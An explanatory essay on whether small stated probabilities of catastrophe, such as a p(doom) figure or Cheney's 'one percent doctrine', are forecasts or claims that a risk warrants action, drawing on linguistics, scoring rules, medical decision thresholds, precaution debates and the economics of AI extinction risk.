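# Small stated probabilities as claims that a catastrophe is serious enough to act on

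## Three things a small stated probability can say

People who warn of rare disasters often put a number on them. An engineer may speak of a 1 percent chance that a dam fails, and a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) of a 10 percent chance that the technology ends in catastrophe. In the AI debate, a person's "p(doom)" is the probability he or she states that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Many of these figures are forecasts, but people also use low numbers to say that an event is possible, or that it is likely enough to require action. Anyone responding to such a figure needs to know which meaning the speaker intends. Arguing that the chance is 4 percent rather than 10 corrects a forecast, but it doesn't rebut a warning that would be equally justified at 4 percent.

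A speaker can use the sentence "there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" in three ways. As an estimate, the number gives a degree of belief or a frequency, so 4 percent or 20 percent would be a different claim. As a possibility marker, it means roughly "this could happen, don't rule it out", and its exact size matters little; 5 or 15 percent would have done. As a threshold marker, it means that the risk is high enough to require a response, so any number above that threshold would serve.

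Philosophers had a similar dispute over the word "probably" long before people began stating a p(doom). Stephen Toulmin held that "it will probably rain this evening" is a guarded assertion that it will rain, and that its content includes no probability. Botting (2018) replies that "probably" always refers to a probability, even if speakers also use the sentence to do something else. The same reply applies to numbers. Someone can sincerely believe that the probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent and mention it because 10 percent is alarming, so the readings do not exclude one another.

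*Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* describes linguists' threshold theories, in which a word such as "likely" denotes a cutoff on the probability scale. In Herbstritt and Franke's (2018) *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, the cutoff for "likely" depends on context. It can be very low when the event is deadly. In the Scottish avalanche study *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. The study suggests that some forecasters consider even a 10 percent chance of triggering an avalanche high. If "likely" can mean "likely enough to stay off the slope", "10 percent" could plausibly mean that sometimes too.

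There is still a decent argument for taking numbers at face value. A speaker who only wants to say "it could happen" can use those words, and numbers are more exact. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both, and the formats with numbers produced better agreement with the intended meaning on all three of their measures. But their experiment fixed the intended meaning beforehand, so it doesn't show what speakers use numbers to say outside an experiment.

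### Belief, frequency and the missing scorecard

The estimate reading has two versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes probability as a person's degree of confidence from probability as a physical feature of the world, independent of what anyone thinks. The simplest physical account is finite frequentism, which defines the probability of an attribute in a reference class as the share of the class's actual members that have it. This works well for car accidents but badly for events that happen once or never. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and some events, such as a particular presidential election, can't be repeated.

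A frequency also depends on the reference class. The encyclopedia's example is a man's chance of living to 80, which differs according to whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. For a catastrophe from AI, the choice of class practically determines the answer. The frequency of human extinction is zero among past inventions, but it can't be calculated for inventions more capable than their inventors because there are no cases to count. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person. On his view, a 10 percent chance of extinction could not be an estimate of anything, and anyone who stated it would have to be using the number for something else. But most people who give such figures mean a degree of belief, which makes sense for a one-off event.

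What it lacks is a check. Weather forecasters have one, which *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) puts simply: over a long period it should rain on about 20 percent of the days for which the forecaster gave 20 percent. A forecaster whose numbers match the frequencies in this way is calibrated. Scoring rules grade forecasts one by one. Under the Brier score, a common choice, the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone whose real degree of belief is q and who announces p should expect a penalty of

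q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p equals q. Honesty is the best policy, which is what makes the rule "proper". To apply it, someone has to pin the question down first. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for AI forecasting agents, list what that takes: the exact event, the source of the measurement and the date on which the question resolves.

"A 10 percent chance of catastrophe" usually comes with none of these. Suppose the speaker supplies them all, and the question becomes whether humanity will go extinct by 2100. Ann says 10 percent and Ben says 1 percent. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives, Ann's penalty will be 0.01 and Ben's will be 0.0001, and someone who had said zero would beat them both. Any score that can be recorded therefore favours the lower number, even if Ann is right.

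Ben's win is also weak evidence for his view. Ann expected survival with 90 percent confidence and Ben with 99, so humanity's survival shifts the odds between their views by a factor of only 1.1. If the risk were repeatable, enough trials would settle the matter. A run of 29 trials without a disaster would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if the risk were 10 percent per trial, and about a 75 percent chance if it were 1 percent. But we can't run repeated trials of extinction. Forecasts of a catastrophe that left survivors would be easier to score, and forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve sooner, but no record can show that skill at forecasting elections carries over to a unique event decades away.

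Long-run forecasts cannot be scored for a long time, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, so researchers have tried substitutes. The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, asked participants to predict each other's forecasts as well as the events. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions) in the top fifth at predicting others put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7 percent. Among subject experts, the corresponding estimates were 1.1 and 32 percent. *The Returns to Science* takes this as a sign that people who understand their opponents' arguments best hold lower estimates. That may be so, but people whose own estimates are near the consensus will also find the consensus easy to guess.

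A related method, reciprocal scoring, grades people by how closely they match a group's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two experiments on it. In the one whose outcomes later became known, the method produced reports about as accurate as those from proper scoring. In the other, nobody could observe the outcome, and the experiment only demonstrated how to run the procedure. For questions like that, the method uses agreement as a substitute for accuracy, but nobody can test how well the substitute works.

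Ann may still be sincere, but she doesn't face the pressure that keeps a weather forecaster's number in line with the forecaster's belief. She could use her number for something other than reporting her belief without anyone catching her.

### Two sentence forms

A speaker who says "even a 1 percent chance warrants action" is making a conditional threshold statement. It concerns the action threshold, written p*, which is the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the downsides of acting and the harm at stake. The speaker puts p* at or below 1 percent but does not say how likely the harm is, so he could believe the actual chance is one in a billion without contradicting himself. A speaker who says "the risk is 10 percent" asserts a probability but leaves p* unstated. For example, a surgeon who quotes a 10 percent risk of complications may go on to recommend the operation.

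A number is read differently in a rule for action than in an estimate of risk. Cummins and Franke (2021), in *Rational Interpretation of Numerical Quantity in Argumentative Contexts*, point out that a bare numeral can be exact, as in "I have three children", or a lower bound, as in "people with three children are entitled to extra benefits", which also covers people with four. Numbers in rules tend to be read as lower bounds, so "a 1 percent chance warrants action" covers 1 percent and everything above it, while "the risk is 10 percent" means about 10 percent.

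Listeners combine one speaker's threshold for action with another's forecast. Someone who has accepted that a 1 percent chance is enough to act on, and then hears a forecast of 10 percent, concludes that the risk is ten times the threshold, although perhaps no single speaker ever said so. Listeners also infer a forecast from a threshold alone. A person who hears "even a 1 percent chance warrants action" will tend to assume that the chance is at least 1 percent, because otherwise the speaker would have had little reason to mention it. Either speaker can later disown the listener's conclusion, since the one who gave the threshold never made a forecast and the one who made the forecast never called for action.

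Cummins and Franke advise taking the speaker's agenda into account, and they note that the agenda is also informative. If a campaigner who wants to alarm the audience says 10 percent, a listener may reasonably infer that the campaigner was not prepared to say 30. So even a probability used only to signal that a risk is serious enough to act on can reveal something about the speaker's beliefs.

Adding "even" shifts the meaning further. Greenberg (2022), in *On the scalar antonymy of only and even*, argues that "even" requires its sentence to be the strongest of the alternatives in play, and adds a sense of "a lot". Part of her evidence is that if John won bronze one year and gold the next, it is odd to say that this year he even won silver. Among claims of the form "a 10 percent chance warrants action", the strongest is the one with the smallest number, because anyone who accepts it for 1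 percent must accept it for 5 and 10. So "even a 1 percent chance warrants action" presents 1 percent as the lowest figure under discussion, and the threshold for action as lower than one would expect. In "the risk may even be 10 percent", the strongest claim is the one with the largest number, so "even" presents 10 percent as the highest figure under discussion.

"Only", by contrast, marks the weakest alternative under consideration and rules out the stronger ones, on Greenberg's account, so "there is only a 10 percent chance" excludes a 20 percent chance. Speakers who use "only" usually also suggest that 10 percent is a small amount, but they can cancel that suggestion without contradiction, as in "only 10 percent, and that is far too much." Coppock and Beaver's *Principles of the Exclusive Muddle* shows that the positive part of what such words convey is "at least". For example, someone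 who calls a payment a mere down payment takes for granted that it is at least a down payment. Similarly, an official who reassures the public that the chance is "only 10 percent" has conceded that it is at least 10 percent.

A speaker who says "at least 10 percent" is sure that the probability is no lower than 10 percent and allows that it may be higher. *At least et al* (Geurts and Nouwen, 2007) argues that "at least four girls danced" conveys both that four certainly did and that more may have, whereas "more than three" conveys only that the number exceeded three. "At least" also suggests that the speaker has no exact figure, which is why, as *Ignorance in context* notes, "a hexagon has at least five sides" sounds wrong from anyone who knows geometry. This suggestion is weaker if the question was whether the risk reaches 10 percent, because "at least 10" is then a complete answer. Lower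 bounds also help to make a quantity look big. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) found that people use phrases like "more than" and "minimum" for large amounts or by default, while they perceive "less than" as a kind of negation.

### Five signs of a threshold marker

Speakers rarely say which meaning they intend, so a listener has to judge from how they use the number. Five habits suggest that a speaker is using it as a threshold marker, to claim that the risk is serious enough to act on, though all five have other possible explanations.

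The speaker may give the same number whatever the time span or event, but degrees of belief have to be arithmetically consistent. If the risk is steady from year to year, 10 percent over a century means about 1 percent in the first decade, and 10 percent per decade means about 65 percent over a century. Extinction is only one of the outcomes in "extinction or a comparable catastrophe", so it cannot be more probable, and giving both 10 percent leaves nothing for the other outcomes. A person who says 10 percent to every version of the question seems to be answering whether the matter is serious. But nearly equal answers can also be consistent. Someone who thinks the danger lies almost entirely in one short transition will give nearly the same figure for 2050 and for 2100, and someone who thinks most AI catastrophes would end in extinction will give nearly the same figure for both definitions.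 Rounding hides the remaining difference, since 8 and 12 both become 10.

The number may also stay the same after news arrives. A person at 10 percent who meets evidence twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not should move to about 18 percent. If the figure is still 10 after years of surprises, it begins to look like a slogan. But an equally strong finding in the other direction would bring it back to exactly 10, and news that the person fully expected should not move it at all. An estimate based on more evidence also moves less. Herbstritt and Franke borrow an example in which a father has seen his son wear green on 500 of 800 days and a friend has seen it on 5 of 8, so both arrive at 62.5 percent. After three more days without green, the father's proportion is still 62 percent, while the friend's drops to 45. Everyone estimating the chance of AI catastrophe is closer to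 the friend's position, so the amount of evidence behind an estimate is a weaker reason for it not to move.

The figures are also usually round, and few people say 9 or 11 percent. A round number is a convenient way to mark a threshold. It can also exaggerate. Cummins and Franke describe how a speaker who wants a quantity to seem large can round 98 people up to "a hundred" without anyone calling it false, and a forecaster can round 8 percent up to 10 in the same way. But speakers often round honestly without mentioning it, as when they tell the time. A precise number can mislead too. Cummins and Franke give the example of a telescope billed as one of the 19 largest, which makes the reader suspect that it ranks exactly 19th. If a forecaster has only a vague sense that the risk is lowish but real, 10 percent is more truthful than 11.3, which would claim too much precision.

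A fourth sign is an answer that changes greatly with the response format, the form in which a survey asks for the probability. If someone writes "10 percent" in one box and "1 in 5,000" in another, it is hard to tell which one they believe. Perhaps they believe neither, and the percentage only meant "enough to worry about". But the formats do not offer the same choices. In whole percentages the smallest answer above zero is 1, so a respondent who believes the chance is 1 in 5,000 has to inflate it fiftyfold or answer zero. People also have little practice with tiny probabilities, so someone with a sincere but very vague belief will choose whatever value the format makes easy to give.

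Finally, the speaker might draw the same conclusion from 3 percent or from 30. This comes closest to defining a threshold marker, since it concerns how the number is used in the argument. But a sincere forecaster with a low threshold would do the same. If p* is 0.1 percent, because the burden of acting is small compared with the harm, then 3, 10 and 30 percent all exceed it, and it is reasonable to treat them alike. It helps to ask the speaker what figure would change the conclusion. The answer "anything under 1 percent" gives the threshold but doesn't settle whether 10 percent is a real estimate. If no figure would change the conclusion, the number was not supporting it.

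Counting signs will not settle a case either, because several of them share a cause. Deep uncertainty alone produces both round numbers and answers that change with the response format, so finding both adds little to finding one. A figure that changes with the format but never with new evidence is more informative, because if a different answer box can shift a belief tenfold, evidence ought to be able to shift it too.

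## The arithmetic of acting on a small probability

Whether a 1 percent chance of disaster warrants action depends on what the action costs and how much it helps. Suppose a disaster would do harm L and has probability p. If nobody acts, the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is pL. Now suppose that for a cost C people can remove a share e of the risk, where e = 1 means all of it and e = 0.1 means a tenth. If they act, they pay C whatever happens and still face an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. Acting is better when

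C + (1 − e)pL < pL

which simplifies to peL > C. The action threshold is therefore

p* = C/(eL)

Suppose the disaster would do 1 trillion dollars of harm and a programme against it costs 10 billion. If the programme removes the whole risk, p* is 1 percent. If it removes a tenth of the risk, p* is 10 percent. If it removes only a hundredth, it breaks even only when the disaster is certain to happen. So "a 1 percent chance warrants action" is incomplete until the speaker names the action. At a 5 percent chance, the fully effective programme is worth five times its cost, and the one that removes a tenth of the risk is worth half its cost.

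Doctors use the same kind of threshold, because they often have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the medical version to a paper that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is better on average when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, which puts the threshold at

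Pt = 1/(1 + B/H)

This is the same formula with different symbols. If the threat is real, acting saves eL and costs C, so B is eL − C. If it is not real, acting only costs C, so H is C. Substituting these values gives Pt = C/(eL).

In medicine, the probability that justifies treatment varies widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. The threshold also depends on the patient's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues work through a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1 percent of patients on a placebo had another clot, against 1.3 percent of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81 percent. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8 percent.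 If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the chance of another clot exceeds 0.048/0.812, or 5.9 percent. Most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. For someone who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, the threshold is 0.3 percent. Patients who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether a 3 percent chance of another clot is worth treating.

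People can also easily count a probability twice. When Djulbegovic and colleagues included the 7.1 percent chance of another clot in both the probability and the size of the harm, the threshold rose to 83 percent, which no doctor follows in practice. Someone weighing AI risk would make the same mistake by starting with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and then reducing the estimated harm because catastrophe is unlikely.

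### Acting on a threat and treating it as certain

The formula also gives a ceiling on spending, since a measure is worth at most peL. If 1 trillion dollars is at stake and the remedy is fully effective, the ceiling is 10 billion dollars at a 1 percent chance and 1 trillion at certainty. US Vice President Dick Cheney proposed treating a 1 percent chance that al-Qaeda was getting help with a nuclear weapon as a certainty, which allows a hundred times the spending that the probability supports. A 50 billion dollar remedy is well worth buying if the disaster is certain, but at a 1 percent chance it costs five times what it saves on average. In *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, the economist Gernot Wagner rejects Cheney's approach but thinks rounding 1 percent down to zero would be just as wrong.

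Sometimes it makes no practical difference whether a catastrophe is likely or just likely enough to act on. After a bomb threat, the people in a building either leave or stay, and if leaving is worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of a bomb, they would do the same at 100 percent. But most responses to large risks can be larger or smaller, so the probability should affect how large a response to choose.

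Treating small chances as certain becomes ruinous when there are many of them. Suppose an agency faces twenty independent threats, each with a 1 percent chance of being real. The expected number of real threats is 0.2, and the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. An agency that treats every threat as certain pays for twenty full responses, or a hundred for each real threat expected. But an agency that dismisses every threat because 1 percent is small runs an 18 percent risk of a disaster it was warned about. If each threat would cause 1 trillion dollars in losses, the expected losses justify spending up to 10 billion per threat and 200 billion in all, while treating every threat as certain would justify 20 trillion. If the threats are not independent, and all twenty warnings are true or false depending on whether one informant is right, the chance that at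 least one is real falls to 1 percent, although the expected number is still 0.2.

In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potentially catastrophic hazards and just as many lesser ones. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the catastrophic hazards, it may have nothing left to spend on an extremely bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

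So far the response has cost only money, but it might also cause a catastrophe of its own. If it does so with probability r, and the two catastrophes are equally bad, acting is better only when peL exceeds C + rL. The threshold becomes

p* = C/(eL) + r/e

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, and a response would remove that threat completely but has a 2 percent chance of causing an equal disaster. Acting raises the expected loss from 10 billion dollars to 20 billion, so it would be a mistake even if the response were free. If the response costs 10 billion dollars, the original threat has to be more than 3 percent likely to justify it. If it also removes only a tenth of the original risk, the threshold rises to 30 percent. Someone who looks only at the original threat will overlook the response's risk, cost and limited effect.

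### What evidence is worth

An agency that weighs expected losses should be willing to pay for evidence, but one that treats a 1 percent chance as a certainty has no use for it, because nothing it learns can change its response. If a threat has a 1 percent chance of being real, the odds are 1 to 99. A finding that is ten times more likely if the threat is real than if it is not raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. An equally strong finding in the other direction lowers the probability to about 0.1 percent.

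*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that doctors have to weigh the costs and benefits of treatment as well as the probability of disease. The same applies to the 50-billion-dollar remedy, which has a threshold of 5 percent and so isn't worth buying at a probability of 1 percent but is at 9 percent. Suppose an investigation would come back positive 90 percent of the time if the threat is real and 9 percent of the time if it is not. Starting from a probability of 1 percent, it would come back positive in about 9.8 percent of cases, and about nine in ten of those positives would be false alarms. An agency that bought the remedy only after a positive result would still spend just 4.9 billion dollars on average and avert 9 billion of expected harm, so the investigation is worth up to about 4.1 billion dollars.

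Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added this option to their model. Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing further. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to calculate both thresholds from the original one and the accuracy of the test. For the investigation above, ignoring its own cost, the thresholds are about 0.5 percent and 32 percent. A 1 percent chance falls between them, so in this example "even a 1 percent chance warrants action" is true of the investigation but false of the 50-billion-dollar remedy.

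### Whether to act and how much to pay

With a harm as large as human extinction, the action threshold can be extremely low. Any money value for extinction is arbitrary, but suppose that each of about 8 billion lives counts as 1 million dollars and that future generations count for nothing. L is then 8,000 trillion dollars. A programme that costs 10 billion dollars and removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 0.00125 percent, or 1 in 80,000, which is far below probabilities of 1, 5 or 10 percent.

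| Probability of extinction | Is the 10-billion-dollar programme worth it? | Most worth paying to remove a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Yes, 800 times the threshold | 8 trillion dollars |
| 5 percent | Yes, 4,000 times the threshold | 40 trillion dollars |
| 10 percent | Yes, 8,000 times the threshold | 80 trillion dollars |

Ann, who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and Ben, who puts it at 1 percent, should both vote for this programme, and they needn't settle their disagreement first. Their disagreement does matter for more expensive measures. A measure that costs 20 trillion dollars and removes the same tenth of the risk has a threshold of 2.5 percent, so Ann should support it and Ben should oppose it. Since a higher forecast justifies more expensive measures, a probability that only means "high enough to act on" is adequate for a debate about whether to do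 anything, but it doesn't settle how much to spend.

The sums in the last column are too large to take literally as budgets, because each additional trillion dollars would require people to give up more valuable things. Avoiding a risk from AI might also mainly mean giving up the technology's benefits, rather than spending money. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, address both problems by measuring well-being instead of money. They ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept to build transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.

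In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without transformative AI and much faster with it, if humanity survives. Let W₀ be total discounted well-being without the technology, W_A the total if it goes well, and p the probability that it causes extinction. If extinction is immediate and has a value of zero, the planner is indifferent between adopting the technology and forgoing it when (1 − p)W_A = W₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W_A.

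The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Growiec and Prettner represent by a coefficient of risk aversion. With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to about 45 percent if the coefficient is 1, 0.28 percent if it is 1.5, and 0.001 percent if it is 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table lists 0.0028 as a proportion.) The drop is so steep because, with any coefficient above 1, well-being has an upper limit no matter how rich people become. At 1.5, the world without transformative AI already has more than 99.7 percent of the well-being of the world where it goes well, so the planner has very little to gain by taking the risk.

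A planner with a coefficient of 1 would therefore build the technology at a risk of 1, 5 or 10 percent, while a planner with a coefficient of 1.5 would refuse at all three. They disagree about the value of growth, so agreeing on one of those forecasts would not settle their disagreement. The exact probability matters when a planner's threshold falls between the forecasts. If transformative AI raised growth only to 5 percent, the planner with a coefficient of 1 would accept a risk of up to 8.7 percent, so it would build at a 5 percent risk and refuse at 10 percent.

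Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk-aversion coefficient above 1, because most estimates for individuals are in that range. But they call applying it to existential risk "uncharted territory", since people's attitudes to ordinary consumption may not show how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. They find broader agreement on paying to reduce the risk. Even a planner who would build the technology despite the danger would pay a great deal to make it safer.

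### Precaution and its own risks

Some people would rather not base decisions about catastrophe on such calculations. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulation of a risky activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle, applied consistently, rules out both. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects some patients from side effects, but others may die without it. In the formula, strong precaution counts the harm from the threat but leaves out the cost of the response and the chance that the response itself causes a disaster.

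Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal to psychology. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. They also tend to focus on a bad outcome and neglect its probability. So someone who responds identically to a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may have stopped thinking about the probability after picturing the outcome, rather than having a low threshold for action.

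But Sunstein accepts that it can be worth spending heavily to prevent terrorist attacks even if the chance of one is relatively low. His criticism also has less force against weaker versions of the principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for instance, says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A government still has to compare costs and benefits to know which measures qualify.

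Reviewing Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the *London Review of Books*, Jeremy Waldron (2008) agrees that a response can cause its own catastrophe, and cites the Iraq war. He objects that Sunstein gives too little attention to who bears the costs and who suffers the harm. If analysts measure a loss by what people would pay to avoid it, they will value poor people's lives less because poor people have less money. The p* formula has the same weakness because L and C are totals, so it can favour a gamble in which one group receives the gains and another suffers most of the deaths.

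The argument for precaution is stronger when the harm is irreversible. If people can pause an activity and resume it later, caution only delays the benefits. Suppose a technology would bring 500 billion dollars in benefits but might also do 1 trillion dollars of harm. Giving it up for good is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 50 percent. Now suppose that waiting a year costs 20 billion dollars and reveals whether the danger is real. If it is, people can abandon the technology and avoid a net loss of 500 billion dollars. Waiting is then better than going ahead immediately if the chance of harm exceeds 4 percent. This argument depends on the year bringing useful information, and delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die before a drug is approved.

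Sunstein himself defends precautions against worst cases in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). One of his reasons is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Another is that politicians may put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Both are compatible with the arithmetic and suggest that governments will often do less than it justifies.

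The formula is harder to use when nobody knows the value of p. *‘We simply do not know’* discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A pays you 100 dollars or gets you shot, and option B pays you 50 dollars or gets you a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, B looks better. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is called maximin. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends it when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the rejected option could end in disaster.

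Sunstein doubts that real policy choices often meet the condition about gains. If people can avoid a catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, they hardly need a principle to justify it. But eliminating the worst case for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still defends maximin against the objection that it assumes infinite risk aversion, because that objection assumes the chooser has probabilities. He also concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, and he includes AI among his examples.

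Lawfare has published an argument that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. The argument is limited to technologies with a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, and Gardiner likewise limits his principle to credible threats. Both conditions require a rough judgment of probability first, because otherwise every imaginable disaster would qualify. A speaker who says "there's at least a 1 percent chance" may be making that judgment, in which case the number is a possibility marker that still matters to the argument.

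Sunstein thinks that people are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. More often, they can say that a risk is between 1 and 5 percent, but nothing more precise. They can then use break-even analysis, which means checking whether the conclusion is the same across the whole range. In one of his examples, a regulation costs 100 million dollars and its benefits are between 150 million and 5 billion, so it is worth adopting even at the low end. The same method works for probabilities. If the threshold p* is 0.5 percent, a risk between 1 and 5 percent warrants action, but if p* is 3 percent, the decision requires a better estimate. Someone who knows only that the risk is above the threshold has a good reason to state a number without defending its exact value, since any figure above the threshold supports the same decision.

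### Chances that may be too small to count

If L is large enough, following the formula can mean taking absurd threats seriously. A stranger might say he will destroy the world unless you give him 10 dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if extinction is valued as a loss of 8,000 trillion dollars, a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth carries an expected loss of 8,000 dollars. Some people conclude that probabilities below a certain size should count as zero. Others reply that the mistake is giving such a threat even a one-in-a-trillion chance, or the value placed on the outcome.

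Particle accelerators have raised this problem in practice. One fear was that they might create strangelets, particles that could turn the Earth into a dense ball of strange matter. Wagner reports upper bounds on the chance of this ranging from 0.0000000002 percent to 0.002 percent per year. With the same dollar value for extinction, the expected loss would range from 16,000 dollars to 160 billion dollars a year. Multiplying an enormous harm by estimates that differ by a factor of ten million gives very little guidance.

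*The Black Hole Case* (2009) covers the legal side of that dispute, including Posner's conjecture that people might demand no compensation for bearing minuscule risks. The article argues that death is no less bad when it comes from an unlikely accident. It also argues against valuing lives differently at different probabilities, because cost-benefit analysis would then no longer protect decisions from people's irrational attitudes to risk.

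Another drawback of a fixed cutoff is that small risks add up. Ten thousand independent dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, would together give a chance of about 1 percent. A government that ignored anything below 1 in 100,000 would ignore them all. A tiny probability can also be well founded. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 50 to 100 million years, so the chance is one or two in a million per century. Wagner still recommends spending 2 to 3 billion dollars to test a way of deflecting asteroids. If extinction is valued at a loss of 8,000 trillion dollars, the expected loss over a century is 8 to 16 billion, which makes his advice at least plausible.

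One percent is not tiny in this sense, since it is roughly the chance that a fair coin will land heads six or seven times in a row, and people routinely take precautions against less likely events. Someone who would ignore a one-in-a-trillion threat can therefore accept the p* formula for a 1 percent risk without contradiction. But if a speaker believes the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million and says "1 percent" to mean that it could happen, a listener who takes the figure as an estimate will justify 10,000 times as much spending as the speaker's belief supports.

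## The one percent doctrine in counterterrorism

The most famous argument for acting on a 1 percent chance comes from a briefing in the White House Situation Room in November 2001. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, about a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met Pakistani nuclear scientists there to discuss what al-Qaeda would need for a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* describes the briefing and takes its title from Cheney's reply.

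At first Cheney did not know how to respond. Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway* quotes the book, in which he calls the matter a "low-probability, high-impact event" and says the country must deal with it "in a way we haven't yet defined". In a longer extract on Digby's Blog, he admits that he is "frankly not sure how we engage". He had decided by the end of the briefing, according to the passage Suskind read aloud in *The One Percent Doctrine*, a PBS NewsHour interview about the book. If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build or develop a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response." He added that it was "not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence", but about the response.

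The public knows these words through Suskind, who was not in the room. Commonweal notes that the book shows events from Tenet's point of view, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* criticizes the book for "too many re-created conversations", although its reviewer accepts that Suskind had high-level sources. Suskind has also varied the wording. In Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he quotes Cheney as speaking of "even a 1% chance" that someone has given terrorists weapons of mass destruction. That is a different event from scientists giving help, and the added "even" makes the threshold sound lower. Both versions express the same general idea, but the exact phrasing is too uncertain to base much on.

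Tenet's 2007 memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, supports the campfire story. According to Dawn, he writes that a Western intelligence service gave the CIA "a remarkable piece of information", namely that two of the scientists had discussed with al-Qaeda how to build a nuclear device. He was also convinced that bin Laden desperately wanted one.

### What the scientists had done

The two scientists were Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhri Abdul Majeed, who had retired from Pakistan's nuclear programme and founded a relief organisation called Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN). *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) gives reasons to take them seriously. Mahmood had worked on uranium enrichment and was the chief designer of a reactor that could make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. Majeed was an expert in nuclear fuels. Mahmood openly supported the Taliban and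 said Pakistan's nuclear capability belonged to all Muslims. He had also written papers suggesting that genies could solve the energy crisis.

A senior Pakistani nuclear official told reporters that the chance that the two had given the Taliban nuclear arms was "zero-less than zero". No probability is less than zero, so he was using the number for emphasis. Other Pakistani officials told the *New York Times* not to take such denials at face value.

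Pakistan had detained both men at American request on 23 October 2001, before the briefing that produced Cheney's remark. Tenet complains in his memoir that the interrogators treated UTN's officials with deference. On 20 December, President George W. Bush added the two scientists and their organisation to a list of supporters of terrorism. The White House said that Mahmood had told al-Qaeda about the infrastructure a nuclear weapons programme needs. Peter Bergen reports for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that Mahmood failed polygraph tests about the meetings, but Bergen found no evidence that al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts ever went "beyond the talking stage".

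The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, came to a similar view. Its *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* compares what US agencies believed before the invasion of Afghanistan with what they learned from it. Searchers found documents about the design of nuclear devices and confirmed al-Qaeda's contacts with Pakistani scientists. But in May 2002, experts from the CIA and the Department of Energy judged that there was still no credible information that al-Qaeda had obtained a nuclear weapon or the fissile material for one.

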